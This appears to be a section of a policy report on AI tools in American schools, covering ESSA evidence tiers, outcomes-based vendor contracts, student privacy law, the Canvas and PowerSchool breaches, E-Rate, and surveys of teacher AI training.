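No state lab could review every digital tool that schools use. An average district uses 2,982 in a year, and reviewing them at ten a month would take about 25 years. Mote's *Written testimony* (2026) gives monthly averages of 1,165 tools for a district's students and 1,045 for its teachers. But the typical student used only 48 tools all year and the typical teacher 50, so most of the 2,982 must reach only a small share of a district's students and teachers. Many of the tools also don't use AI. A lab could do a lot of good by starting with the most popular AI tools, but it would still need some way to screen the rest.

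Mote proposed using the evidence tiers in the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the main federal law on K-12 schooling. The tiers sort evidence by how well it can show that a program helped. She said about 40% of purpose-built tools met one of them, compared with 2% of consumer tools. The figures come from Instructure's *2026 Evidence Report* (2026), which the education software company produced with Mote's InnovateEDU. It covers 150 widely used tools. Government Technology's *Study Finds Most Common Ed-Tech Tools Not Backed by Evidence* gives the split by tier:

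| Tier | What it asks for | Share of purpose-built tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strong | A well-run experiment with random assignment and a clear positive result | 2% |
| 2, moderate | A positive result from comparing similar groups without random assignment | 5% |
| 3, promising | A link between using the tool and better results, after adjusting for other differences | 14% |
| 4, rationale | A research-based reason to expect a benefit, with a study planned or under way | 19% |

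Government Technology describes Tier 1 evidence as a well-designed study with at least 350 participants, a statistically significant benefit and no strong evidence of harm. Eedi's British trial with 2,901 students has the right design and size, though an American district might reasonably ask whether its own schools are similar enough. The tutor trial was larger, with 6,997 American students, but it would not qualify the tutor for Tier 1 because it found no overall gain.

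The Coursemojo studies, which compared users with non-users but did not assign students at random, are the kind of evidence that Tier 2 covers.

Seesaw's *Turning AI Into Literacy Gains* (2026), a company press release, gives an example of Tier 3 evidence. Instructure studied 3,254 students from kindergarten to fifth grade in an Oklahoma district and found that use of Seesaw's learning platform was associated with growth in literacy. But students who use a platform more may also attend school more regularly or have more organized teachers, which could explain some of the growth. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but they rarely measure how organized a teacher is.

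Tier 4 requires no results from the tool itself. Instructure lists its product Canvas, which schools use to run courses online, as meeting this tier. Vendors usually make the case with a logic model, a chart that links what a product does to what students should gain from it. For an AI writing tutor, the chart might link quick feedback to more revision, and more revision to better essays. Even if good research supports each link, the tutor could still fail because students accept its rewrites without reading them.

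Nearly half of Mote's 40% is therefore Tier 4. Only 21% of the purpose-built tools had shown a benefit in any study, and 7% in a study with a proper comparison group. (Government Technology applies the 21% to all 150 tools, but the shares add up to the 40% for purpose-built ones.) These figures may overstate the evidence for AI tools across the market, because popular tools tend to have richer makers who can pay for research.

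The gap between 40% and 2% also partly reflects which companies seek evidence for their products. A company that sells to schools gains from an ESSA rating, while the maker of a general chatbot or video site has little reason to seek one. A product without a rating may still help students, and some trials found that ordinary ChatGPT did. Instructure has a financial interest too, since it sells research services to vendors that want this evidence.

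### Tier 4 as the entry requirement

Mote wanted Tier 4 to be the "non-negotiable ticket" into American classrooms. She acknowledged that it requires only an informed hypothesis about what a tool will do for children and teaching. Even so, 60% of the popular purpose-built tools and nearly all the consumer ones would fail.

Vendors should be able to say what a product is meant to improve, and why, before they ask for class time. A small company can afford to meet this requirement, unlike a large trial, and it gives researchers a definite claim to test. If every new tool needed Tier 1 evidence first, few schools could try anything new, and researchers couldn't run the trials that produce such evidence.

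But Tier 4 would let through GPT Base, the plain chatbot from the Turkish trial. A developer could easily write a plausible logic model for it, in which immediate explanations lead to more practice and more practice leads to better scores. In the trial, students who used it did better during practice but worse on the exam. Nobody could have predicted that from the logic model, and a district that treated Tier 4 as proof of quality would have bought the product.

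Mote's proposal also sets no date by which a vendor must finish its study, so a company could stay at Tier 4 for years with research still in progress. An expiry date on Tier 4 status would fix much of this. Schools might admit a tool on a rationale alone, in a limited number of classrooms, and drop it if the vendor had no results after two school years. They would also have to count disappointing results, or vendors would have good reason to keep their studies small and vague.

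Higher tiers have a related weakness, since one good result can be enough. Suppose a useless product has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck in any single study. A vendor that runs five studies has about a 12% chance of getting at least one such result (1 − 0.975⁵). Running several tests within one study also raises the chance of a lucky result. The Texas study of Coursemojo found one clear gain and one unclear result, and a vendor could advertise only the gain.

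Finally, a rating, like a lab review, covers only the version that researchers studied. The tiers concern learning outcomes, so even a Tier 1 tool could mishandle a student's records or respond badly to a child who mentions self-harm. Mote wanted the evidence requirement in addition to other checks.

### Other checks: indicators, a sandbox and a benchmark

Those other checks are part of the Five EdTech Quality Indicators, a framework from a coalition of education groups that includes Mote's organization. It calls for tools that are safe, interoperable, usable, inclusive and evidence-based. An interoperable tool can exchange data with a school's other systems, so a teacher doesn't have to copy grades from one to another. A usable tool is easy for teachers and students to work with, and an inclusive one serves students with different needs, including those with disabilities. The evidence indicator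 relies on the ESSA tiers.

Districts ask vendors about some of these things more than others. CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey by an association of school technology leaders, found that 56% of districts required vendors to provide safety information, and fewer asked about each of the other four. Many vendors had little to provide. In the study of 150 tools, 33% of purpose-built products had a certification for handling data and 30% had one for interoperability, while no more than 6% of consumer products had either. The figures for accessibility were higher, at 70% for purpose-built products and 50% for consumer products.

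A data certificate doesn't cover a chatbot's replies, so a district would need tests like Delaware's adversarial prompts before it could take "safe" in its everyday sense. Ohio is building a public database around the indicators, which should at least save districts from asking each vendor the same questions.

Utah's Educational Technology Regulatory Sandbox tests tools in real classrooms through supervised, time-limited trials. Mote told the senators that a tool must pass an evaluation there before it can expand statewide. These trials come closer to measuring learning than a document review or a set of prompts does. Mote didn't say whether each trial has a comparison group or lasts long enough for an effect to appear, both of which affect how well it measures learning. She also named no tool that had been through the sandbox and gave no results.

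Her alliance and Arizona State University are also developing a Learning Sciences Benchmark. AI companies commonly use benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, to compare models on accuracy or speed. This one would measure a tool's effect on students' thinking and on their "agency", roughly their control over their own learning. If it only scored a chatbot's replies, it would measure whether the chatbot behaves as good tutors are supposed to. To measure an effect on thinking, the developers would need to test the tool with students, which would make the benchmark more like a trial. Mote didn't explain how they plan to do that. A working version could be useful to the national testing lab she also proposed.

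### Paying vendors for results

Even with all of these checks, the district pays in full if a promising tool doesn't work. Outcomes-based contracting moves some of that risk to the vendor by tying part of the payment to what students achieve. The district takes on duties too, such as getting students to their sessions. Typically, 20% to 60% of the price depends on both sides keeping their promises, according to Education Week (2024). The district gets a discount if the vendor falls short, but it pays the full price, whatever the results, if it breaks its own side of the deal.

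In an invented example, a district buys an AI reading tutor for 500 students at $400 each, a total of $200,000. Of each $400, $160 depends on results. The district promises that every student will use the tutor for an hour a week, and the vendor promises that those who do will reach a certain score on the spring reading test.

| What happened | Students | Price per student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
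| Used the tutor as agreed and reached the score | 220 | $400 | $88,000 |
| Used the tutor as agreed but missed the score | 180 | $240 | $43,200 |
| Did not use the tutor enough | 100 | $400 | $40,000 |
| All students | 500 | | $171,200 |

The district saves $28,800 because 180 students missed the target. It also spends $40,000 on 100 students who hardly used the tutor. A principal who sees that expense will probably take more interest in attendance next year.

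The most useful effect of the contracts may be that students use the software more. In the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy, students had an AI tutor but seldom opened it. Digital Promise's *New Report* (2026), on the first districts to buy software under these contracts, says they raised usage to ten times the usual rate. Students can't learn from a tool they don't use, though more use doesn't guarantee more learning.

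The approach is still small. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026) counts 46 completed contracts, up from five when the program began. The center, a nonprofit that promotes the method and helps districts use it, values the 2025 contracts at $28 million on its website, with 42% of that depending on outcomes. Districts spend about $100 billion a year on outside services, according to a federal figure cited by K-12 Dive. A new Michigan law may speed adoption by requiring schools to use such contracts to get money from a $50 million fund for online tutoring.

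Vendors achieved 56% of the contracted outcomes in 2025, up from 50% at the start. The center presents this as improvement, and it may be, but the percentage depends on how hard the targets were. It also doesn't show how many students would have met those targets anyway.

### The Duval County study

Mote's main example was Duval County, Florida, where an AI reading tutor called Amira made second-graders 28 percentage points more likely to be proficient in English language arts. The district bought Amira under an outcomes-based contract. A Harvard SDP training exercise, presented with Duval's research director, describes a program of this kind for about 2,000 students in grades 2 to 4 working below grade level.

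The result comes from an evaluation of eight districts by WestEd (2026), a research organization, for the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting. WestEd used the districts' own eligibility rules to compare students just below the cutoff for getting the tutor with those just above it. Suppose students who score below 40 on a fall test get the tutor. A student who scores 39 and one who scores 41 are probably very similar readers, but only the first gets help. If the students just below the cutoff later do much better than those just above it, the tutor is a likely reason. This comparison is much more convincing than one between all students who used the tutor and all who didn't, because those groups would have started at very different levels.

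A gain of 28 percentage points is very large. If 30% of the comparison students were proficient, about 58% of the tutored students would be. But the estimate rests mostly on students near the cutoff, so it applies best to them and less to the weakest readers. For the same reason, it is less precise than one would expect from a study of 2,000 students.

Education Week (2026) reported no similar gain for older students. Mote concluded that success "depends entirely on developmental readiness", but one program in one district can't establish that. Younger children's need for decoding practice could explain the difference, but the older children in the program may also have had more serious reading problems, or their tests may have measured skills the tutor didn't teach. Whichever explanation is right, it makes sense for principals to ask for results by grade.

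WestEd set out to evaluate ten programs in this way but managed only four, according to KQED's *How Can Schools Ensure Their Vendors Deliver Results For Students?* Three of the four showed gains. The fourth, an online tutoring program, ran for only about two months. For the other six, schools had not clearly separated the students who should have been included from those who should not. Some schools filled empty tutoring places with higher-achieving students, and one district gave reading software to every first-grader with less than a perfect score on a kindergarten test. The six programs that WestEd couldn't measure may have done better or worse than the four it could.

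Mote used Duval as evidence for the contracts as well as the tutor, but the study can't separate the effect of the contracts from that of the coaching that came with them. Each district received about $80,000 worth of coaching from the center to help it set targets, watch attendance and fix problems during the year. Districts might have done just as well with the coaching and an ordinary contract. The center is now trying a version that costs under $10,000 per district, which should show how much the expensive coaching mattered.

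The contracts did not clearly save money either. WestEd did not do a formal cost-effectiveness analysis, but districts reported spending about as much as usual, and some vendors said they had lost money. K-12 Dive quotes a more favorable interpretation, that districts may get more intensive service at a similar price.

### How payment by results can go wrong

Paying for a score gives both sides the wrong incentives. In the invented example, suppose 180 of the 400 students who used the tutor properly would have reached the target with ordinary lessons. Then only 40 of the 220 who succeeded did so because of the tutor, but the vendor still collects $28,800 in performance payments for the other 180. The program therefore cost $4,280 for each additional successful student ($171,200 ÷ 40).

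If a contract pays a vendor when students reach a fixed target score, the vendor can improve its results without improving its product by enrolling students just short of the target, who need only a little progress. Students who are far behind are less likely to earn it the payment. The schools in WestEd's study that gave spare places to stronger students were apparently just filling seats, but under such a contract the same decision would have made the vendor look better.

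The choice of test matters as much. A contract based on scores inside the practice program would have paid the makers of GPT Tutor in full. A vendor's own test carries the same risk, because the tutor can drill students on the kinds of questions in the test. Targets can also be too easy. The center says that math tutoring in Duval rose from 53% to over 100% of contracted outcomes, which could mean excellent tutoring, a generous target or both.

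Even the attendance rule can backfire. In the invented example, a vendor receives $400 for a struggling student who skips sessions and $240 for one who attends but misses the target, so it has no financial reason to get the absent student to attend. The district, by contrast, may be tempted to record a session as complete when the child logged in but ignored the lesson.

Districts and vendors can prevent most of this by settling the details before the program starts. They can choose students by a fixed cutoff, use a test the vendor doesn't control, and base payment on gains beyond those of similar students outside the program. Sean Tanner, a WestEd researcher, likes the contracts partly because they create natural experiments of this kind. But a district needs enough students near the cutoff and someone who can do the analysis, and the WestEd researchers expected districts with few resources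 to find the approach much harder. Small vendors may also struggle if they can't wait until summer for 40% of their income.

Payment by results also comes after students have spent months with the tool. A refund doesn't make up for a lost year of reading practice, and a contract that pays for spring test scores doesn't measure what students can do without the tutor two years later. Delaware's prompts can catch a dangerous reply before any child sees it, while a contract like Duval's can show that a harmless tutor isn't teaching third-graders anything. A district that can afford only one would be wise to start with the safety tests for any tool that holds open-ended conversations with students, and with the contract for an expensive program that mostly drills them.

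## Protecting student data and school networks

A district that tests a tool, or pays for it based on results, still has to give the vendor information about its students. Schools often lose track of that information, and Delaware's scan found that some could not tell whether or how their AI tools processed it.

Mote told the senators that purpose-built tools operate under formal contracts that "ensure strict compliance" with two federal privacy laws, FERPA and COPPA. She said consumer platforms have broad public terms that let companies use children's data to train future models. Five weeks earlier, the Department of Education had told one of the largest school software companies in writing that FERPA violations had probably occurred.

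### One essay, two accounts

Suppose a 12-year-old pastes an essay about her parents' divorce into her school's AI writing tutor to get help with it. The vendor stores the essay with her name and class, which it already has from the district. If the vendor rents its AI model from another company, as many do, it also sends the essay there to get a reply. That company may keep its own copy for a while, for instance to check for misuse, so two companies may hold her account of the divorce. The vendor also saves the reply and may show the exchange to her teacher.

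A good contract lets the vendor use a student's essay only to run the AI tutor, holds the company that supplies the model to the same limit, forbids training on student work, and sets a date for deleting everything.

If she pastes the essay into a public chatbot from her own account, it may go to only one company, but the school has no say in what the company does with it. The company's standard terms apply, and they may allow it to train on the conversation. Some large chatbots let users turn off training, so Mote's description is too broad, but few 12-year-olds will look for the setting. The chat may stay on the company's servers until she deletes it, and deleting it doesn't undo any training already done.

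AI companies sell schools versions of the chatbots they offer the public, so a product's name doesn't show which arrangement applies. A student could use the same chatbot under a district contract in class and under her own account that evening.

Leaving out a student's name protects privacy less than teachers may expect. Student Privacy Compass' *2025 EdTech Guide* (2025) includes indirect details in its definition of student personally identifiable information if they identify someone when combined. The special education teacher who gave ChatGPT a student's reading level, test data and interests left out the name, but in a small school those details might still identify the child.

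### When a vendor counts as a "school official"

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) protects education records, which are broadly the records about a student kept by a school or someone acting for it. A school generally needs a parent's consent before it discloses identifiable information from these records. Venzke explained in testimony to a House committee that this rule has 16 exceptions, and software vendors often rely on the one for "school officials".

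That exception originally let schools share records with their own teachers and staff. The Department of Education extended it to outside companies in 2008, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Making EdTech Companies Liable Under FERPA*. A vendor qualifies if it does work the school would otherwise give to employees and the school directly controls how the vendor uses and keeps the records. The vendor may use the records only for the school's purposes and may not share them without authorization.

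An AI tutor or essay grader easily meets the first condition. Direct control is harder because principals can't watch what happens on a vendor's servers, so in practice it consists largely of promises in a contract. According to *Ask the FERPA Professors*, a column from AACRAO, an association of college registrars, FERPA doesn't explicitly require a written contract, but the department considers one the clearest proof of control.

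According to the trade publication VKTR, training a model on students' prompts to improve a product is a prohibited use of their records. A vendor might argue that a better model also benefits the school, but a district can avoid that dispute with a contract that bans training outright.

Parents can't sue a school for breaking FERPA. The Department of Education investigates, and if a school still doesn't comply, the department can withhold federal funds, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The school faces that penalty even when a vendor caused the violation.

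### When a school can consent for parents

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) regulates companies whose online services are aimed at children under 13, or who know they are collecting personal information from children that age. These companies normally need a parent's consent, but a school district can give it instead if the company uses the data solely for education and not commercially, K-12 Dive reports. A district could therefore approve an AI writing tutor for a 12-year-old, but it couldn't let the vendor use her essay to choose advertisements for her.

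The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, published an amended rule in April 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026, to comply. According to the National Law Review, companies' notices must now tell parents more about who else receives a child's data, and companies need separate consent to share it with third parties unless the service depends on the sharing. Braswell's *Enforcement Begins Soon for Significant COPPA Rule Amendments* explains that the rule also sets requirements for data retention and security. A tutoring company that wanted to sell children's essays to an AI developer would need separate permission for the sale, in addition to permission to run the tutor.

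The FTC had also proposed writing the school's power to consent into the rule. According to its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the agency dropped the idea to avoid a conflict with possible changes to the FERPA regulations and would keep following its existing guidance. PIPC, a privacy group, called this "a flimsy excuse" that left schools and parents uncertain. Districts can carry on as before, but they are relying on guidance, which an agency can change more easily than a rule.

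COPPA and FERPA leave large gaps. A 15-year-old who confides in a chatbot on her own phone is too old for COPPA, and FERPA doesn't cover the conversation because it isn't a school record. There is another gap when a teacher types a student's details into a free chatbot. COPPA concerns information collected from children, and the teacher is an adult. FERPA restricts what the school may disclose, but the chatbot company may have promised the school nothing. Neither law deals with whether a chatbot's replies are safe or correct.

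### The PowerSchool and Canvas breaches

At the hearing, Blunt Rochester cited the 2024 breach at PowerSchool, which sells software for managing student records. The breach exposed the information of 62 million students and 9.5 million teachers, and she called it the largest breach of children's educational data in American history, K-12 Dive reported.

The breach at Canvas, Instructure's course platform, was more recent. On EdTech's *A Technical Deep Dive Is Not a Crisis Response*, a newsletter article about the company's briefing for customers, gives the sequence:

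- On April 22, 2026, attackers used Canvas's free service for individual teachers to send a support ticket containing hidden code.
- On April 25, an Instructure support employee opened the ticket, and the code ran with that employee's access.
- From April 28 to 30, the attackers copied data. Instructure noticed on April 29 and had shut them out by April 30.
- On May 6, Instructure told customers that Canvas was fully operational. The next day the attackers used a second, related flaw to post a ransom note in roughly 300 accounts, and the company took Canvas offline.

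ShinyHunters, the group behind the attack, claimed to have taken 3.65 terabytes of data on about 275 million people at 9,000 schools worldwide. In a May 12 letter from the Senate HELP Committee (2026), the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, and Tuberville presented the hackers' figure of 275 million as an estimate, although one of the two articles they cited for their figures has "Hacker Claims" in its headline. They also wrote that about 30 million people use Canvas, so the larger number, if right, must include many former users or people missing from the smaller count.

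Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) counts at least 343 million people in breach notices filed in the first half of the year. Instructure accounts for nearly 80% of that total, or roughly 270 million people. This is so close to the attackers' figure that it may not be an independent count.

According to Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026), the attackers took usernames, email addresses, course names, enrollment information and messages, but not passwords or submitted coursework. Schools waited more than four months to learn what data their own students had lost. In late July, Portland State University could tell people only that the attackers had taken messages, because Instructure was still analyzing the contents, according to the university's *Cybersecurity Incident* (2026). In September, Instructure gave customers data confirming that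 the breach involved messages from 2019 to May 2026, according to the University of Melbourne's *Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident* (2026). Melbourne contacted a small number of students whose messages might put them at greater risk of identity theft.

Instructure announced on May 11 that it had reached an agreement with the attackers, who returned the data and sent "shred logs" as proof that they had destroyed their copies. The Department of Education understood that the company had agreed to pay a ransom. Portland State warned that it couldn't verify any of this, and a log can show that somebody deleted a file but can't rule out other copies. In October, Melbourne still understood that the data was not public.

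Neither breach shows any sign that AI was involved. PowerSchool traced its breach to a stolen login, and the Canvas attackers relied on hidden code and an employee doing a routine task. They could have used AI to write the code without anyone knowing, but the technique is much older than ChatGPT. Cassidy and Tuberville warned in their letter that attackers increasingly use AI, but did not claim that these attackers had.

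AI may matter more for what a future attacker could steal. The messages were probably the most sensitive part of the Canvas data. A chatbot's records are almost all messages, and many are more personal than a question about homework.

### Do contracts "ensure strict compliance"?

Several of Utah's public colleges had contracts with Instructure and supplied student data for Canvas as FERPA permits, according to the Utah System of Higher Education's *Instructure Data Incident Public Notice* (2026). The attackers still obtained the colleges' data. In a May 12 letter to Instructure, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) wrote that "violations of FERPA likely occurred". This view was preliminary, and the department asked for more evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that contracts ensure compliance. A contract sets out a vendor's obligations and gives the school grounds for complaint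 if the vendor doesn't meet them.

The breach came through a free service that teachers could join without a school contract, so a district with strong contract terms could still lose data through accounts it didn't manage. *Technology Security Alert* (2026), from the Education Department's Federal Student Aid office, advises schools to remove or disable such accounts wherever possible, require a second login step everywhere, and check that companies connected to their systems have no unnecessary access to student data.

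A contract can still do a lot to limit the damage. If Canvas had kept only a year of messages, the attackers could not have taken students' messages from 2019. Utah's system believes that earlier precautions by its colleges may have reduced how much the attackers took. The department's list of requested documents would also be useful to a district before it signs a contract. The list includes the company's risk assessments, records of software updates, and results of simulated attacks by outside testers.

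Penalties for exposing student data tend to be slow and small. Illuminate Education, a school software vendor, agreed in late 2025 to pay $5.1 million to settle claims by three states over a 2021 breach, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Settlement Against Illuminate Education Highlights Expanding Enforcement of Student Data Privacy Laws*. The breach exposed information on millions of students, including their disabilities and coded medical details, so the settlement works out to less than $3 a student.

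Mote's case would have been stronger if she had claimed that a contract gives a school some control over how student data is used for training, shared and deleted, which a student with a personal account mostly lacks. She was right to keep privacy standards in her lighter rules for low-risk tools, since years of private messages were exposed through Canvas without a chatbot being involved. The problem also extends beyond classroom software. In October 2026, *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, 2026) reported a theft involving ETS, the contractor that helps run California's mandatory state tests, which are harder for families to avoid than an app.

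### E-Rate and school networks

Blunt Rochester told the hearing that 52% of American school districts had a cybersecurity incident in 2025. Mote asked Congress to protect E-Rate, the federal program that gives schools and libraries discounts on internet access, and to expand the program's cybersecurity pilot.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs E-Rate, which costs about $3 billion a year. The program helps pay for the internet connection to a school building and for equipment that carries the signal inside, such as switches and wireless access points. Schools that take the money for internet access must filter obscene material and have an internet safety policy. The policy must address hacking and the unauthorized disclosure of children's personal information, according to the FCC's *Ensuring Children’s Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026).

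The pilot, which the FCC set up in 2024, provides $200 million over three years for security services and equipment, or about $67 million a year. That is roughly 2% of what E-Rate costs. Mote wanted predictable funding for advanced firewalls and for endpoint protection, which guards individual computers. These can help stop attackers from shutting down a district's network. They would not have helped with the Canvas breach, since Portland State reported that none of its own systems were affected.

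She argued that districts couldn't pay for this themselves, because 65% have no dedicated cybersecurity budget and 51% face rising insurance premiums. Her footnote for those figures cites CoSN's 2023 survey, though she uses the 2026 one elsewhere, so the percentages may have changed. Districts without a dedicated budget may pay for security from general technology funds, so the 65% figure doesn't measure how many spend too little.

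The FCC is reviewing E-Rate, though AI chatbots are not the review's focus. The commission circulated its plan on June 4, 2026, twelve days before the hearing, and adopted it on June 25. Chairman Brendan Carr and Commissioner Olivia Trusty voted for it and Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, according to Broadband Communities' *FCC’s E-Rate Review to Investigate Screen Time Impacts for Kids* (2026). The review came as several states passed or considered limits on classroom screen time, Education Week reported. The commission asked how E-Rate could help limit screen time, and whether to narrow the program now that far more schools are connected.

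The vote opened a period for public comment and did not change the discounts. Any cut would need a further decision, and there was no public sign of one by early December 2026. A weakness in the case for narrowing the program is that much of E-Rate's money goes toward monthly internet bills, which a rural school still has to pay after the discount has helped it get online.

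## Training teachers

Most of the other guardrails depend on what teachers know. Better firewalls can't stop a teacher from pasting a student's records into a free chatbot, so she has to know why she shouldn't. A teacher who has never seen AI invent a detail in a special education plan may not look for one, and a state's report on a math tutor does little good if nobody at the school knows how to use the tutor well. Marten, Mote and Jones all treated training as a condition for the other guardrails, but each had a different kind of training in mind.

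Marten cared most about training. She told the senators that it can't be an "afterthought" or a "tiny line item" once a district has bought a big AI platform, according to K-12 Dive. She wanted teachers to have coaching, time to learn, and a say in how they use the tools. A coach can watch a lesson, discuss it with the teacher and come back a month later, which a workshop presenter can't do. Coaches also cost far more, and Marten didn't say how many teachers each one should support.

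Mote asked for training in the cognitive science of classroom technology, so that teachers can recognize cognitive surrender and notice when a student has mistaken a chatbot's sympathy for real feeling. She also wanted schools to pay teachers for checking AI output, evaluating tools and dealing with cheating. In *Ranking Member Bonamici Opening Remarks at Subcommittee Hearing*, Bonamici (2026) cited testimony that a third of students reported personal conversations with AI on school devices or platforms. Only one teacher in ten had received training or information on what to do if a student's AI use seemed harmful.

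Jones wanted teachers to learn to teach particular material. His company's units fit into existing courses, which he said requires heavy spending on training and coaching. This approach raises training costs because it involves more teachers. A separate AI elective may need one trained teacher per school, while units spread across math, science, social studies and career education may need twenty.

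### How many teachers have had training

Mote gave the senators two figures on AI training for teachers. She wrote that 57% of schools and districts had provided no professional development on the safe use or monitoring of AI, and she told the hearing that "barely half" of schools had provided any on AI since 2022. The two don't necessarily conflict, because the written figure covers a narrower kind of training. A school that ran one workshop on planning lessons with ChatGPT would count as a provider in the spoken figure, but not necessarily in the written one. The 57% comes from a 2025 white paper by Carnegie Learning, which sells math software and teacher training. Mote didn't say how many people the company surveyed or how it chose them, and K-12 Dive's report gives no source for "barely half".

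Education Week's figure of 58% is the share of teachers who had attended at least one session on AI by March 2026, Vilcarino reported. All three figures could be right, because a school that has trained three of its forty teachers can count as providing training, and a teacher who joined a union webinar can count as trained even if her school offered none.

Other national surveys differ in similar ways. The trade publication MeriTalk reported a federal survey of principals. Education Week reported a survey of about 300 districts by RAND, a research organization, and a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) that asked teachers only about training from their own school or district. *AI Early Adopters* (Dusseault, Haderlein and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer RAND figure for teachers. *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026) reports a survey by Gallup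 and the Walton Family Foundation that asked 2,069 teachers about guidance instead of training.

| Survey | Who it counts | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Learning, 2025 | Schools and districts | No training on safe use or monitoring of AI | 57% |
| Federal survey, December 2024 | Schools | Trained at least some teachers on AI | 59% |
| RAND, fall 2024 | Districts | Trained teachers on AI | 48% |
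| CDT, 2024–25 school year | Teachers | Had any AI training from their school or district | 48% |
| RAND, 2025–26 | Teachers | Had any AI training from their school or district | 55% |
| EdWeek Research Center, February–March 2026 | Teachers | Had at least one session on AI | 58% |
| Gallup, February–March 2026 | Teachers | Had no formal guidance on using AI at work | 82% |

The share of teachers with any AI training rose from 13% in 2023 to 42% in October 2024 and 50% in fall 2025, according to EdWeek Research Center surveys reported in *Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast* (Langreo, 2025).

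### One session or many

Heubeck (2026), in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*, breaks down the 58% of teachers who had received AI training: 22% of teachers had attended multiple sessions and 9% had ongoing training, which leaves about 27% with just one session. A single session could be an hour on writing emails to parents. In the fall 2025 survey, 14% had attended multiple sessions and 5% had ongoing training, so the share with more than one session rose from 19% to 31% in a few months. The later survey covered 651 teachers, so sampling error could move its figures by about four points, but a 12-point rise is probably real.

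Few teachers seem to think they have had enough training in AI. Only 2% told RAND that their training was substantial, according to Dusseault and colleagues. In written testimony, Mote cited a 2024 Youngstown State University survey in which 69% lacked substantial training in using AI in class. That would leave up to 31% who had it, which is hard to reconcile with 2%. Different samples and wording could explain some of the gap, and "substantial" doesn't refer to a fixed number of hours.

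The content of the sessions matters too. Anthony Salutari Jr., a Connecticut high school principal, told Heubeck that his school began with lesson planning, scheduling and emails, and found it harder to move on to using AI in teaching. *What Teachers Want From Generative AI Professional Learning* (Nucci, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 60 educators and describes training as sporadic and disconnected from schools' priorities for instruction. A school trying to improve seventh-grade writing, for example, would get more from a session on when AI feedback helps students revise than from a general tour of chatbots.

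Training also can't replace a decision about what the school allows. In the Gallup survey, 34% of teachers had received no guidance and another 48% had received only informal guidance, such as advice from a colleague or a shared understanding. 58% had received no guidance on grading and feedback. A teacher can leave a good workshop knowing how to get useful comments from a chatbot and still not know whether her district permits it. An assistant principal at a high school in Streator, Illinois, told Langreo that leaders were waiting for the state before writing a policy, while some teachers felt "a little bit lost".

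### Who misses out

Poorer districts started later and haven't caught up. In fall 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones, MeriTalk reported. *AI Early Adopters* gives newer figures of 87% for high-income districts and 62% for low-income ones. Training spread quickly in both groups, but the gap narrowed only from 28 points to 25. Poorer districts are now roughly where richer ones were in 2024. Axios' *AI's education explosion leaves teachers in the dark* (2026) reports that teachers in wealthier schools are also more likely to get guidance.

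A district that offers training may also reach only some of its teachers. Nearly all the district leaders RAND surveyed said their sessions were optional, according to K-12 Dive. In the EdWeek survey, 13% of teachers were not at all eager to learn about using AI in their teaching, and 24% were only slightly eager. Optional sessions probably attract the enthusiasts first. But even a skeptical teacher who never uses a chatbot needs to know how students use them, because her students will hand in work they made with one.

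### Title II-A and Title IV-A

Mote asked Congress to "fully fund" two existing federal grants and widen what schools may spend them on. Both are part of the Every Student Succeeds Act and go to districts by formula, so districts don't have to compete for them.

Title II-A (Supporting Effective Instruction) pays for recruiting, training and keeping good teachers and principals, and can pay for reducing class sizes. The federal government sends the money to states, which pass nearly all of it to districts under a formula based 80% on the number of children in poverty and 20% on the total number of children. Poor districts therefore get more per student, which should help with the training gap if they choose to spend the money on AI training.

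Title IV-A, called Student Support and Academic Enrichment, covers a broad education, student health and safety, and the effective use of technology. A district that gets $30,000 or more must spend at least 20% on each of the first two and some on technology. The district can use no more than 15% of its technology money for devices, software and other infrastructure. That limit leaves most of the technology money for things like training, but a district may spend very little on technology overall.

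Congress provided about $2.2 billion for Title II-A and $1.4 billion for Title IV-A in fiscal year 2025. The United States has roughly 3.2 million public school teachers, so Title II-A comes to about $700 per teacher, before districts pay for anything else the grant covers. That would easily cover a half-day workshop, but probably not a year of regular coaching.

The law already reflects Marten's view of one-off workshops. It defines professional development as sustained and closely tied to classroom work, and excludes stand-alone and one-day events. The single session that about 27% of teachers have had would not meet that definition by itself. Paying teachers to check AI output is ongoing work rather than training, which may be why Mote wanted Congress to widen the permitted uses.

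The Trump administration's budget for fiscal 2026 proposed merging both grants and 16 other programs into a single $2 billion grant, far less than the $3.6 billion these two received on their own. Congress did not adopt the merger. In July 2025 the administration also withheld money from both grants for several weeks. This uncertainty favors the weakest form of training, a visiting speaker, because a superintendent who doubts that next year's grant will arrive can't safely hire a coach.

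In her written testimony, Mote didn't say how much it would cost to fully fund either grant. More grant money wouldn't necessarily go to AI training, since districts already use these grants for many other purposes. Legis1 reports that some bills, including the K–12 AI Literacy and Readiness Act, would pay for that training directly.

### Training from unions, associations and AI companies

Other organizations already offer training on a scale few states can match. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged $23 million in 2025 to the American Federation of Teachers, a union, for an academy intended to train 400,000 teachers, Sparks reported. That is about $58 a teacher, which could pay for an online course or a short workshop, but Marten's kind of coaching would need much more money from other sources.

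In February 2026, Google announced a larger plan to train 6 million teachers in AI literacy with ISTE+ASCD, an organization for education technology and curriculum staff. The United States has fewer than 4 million K-12 teachers, so the target must include other educators. West Virginia is training its teachers to use Microsoft's Copilot for lesson plans and other materials.

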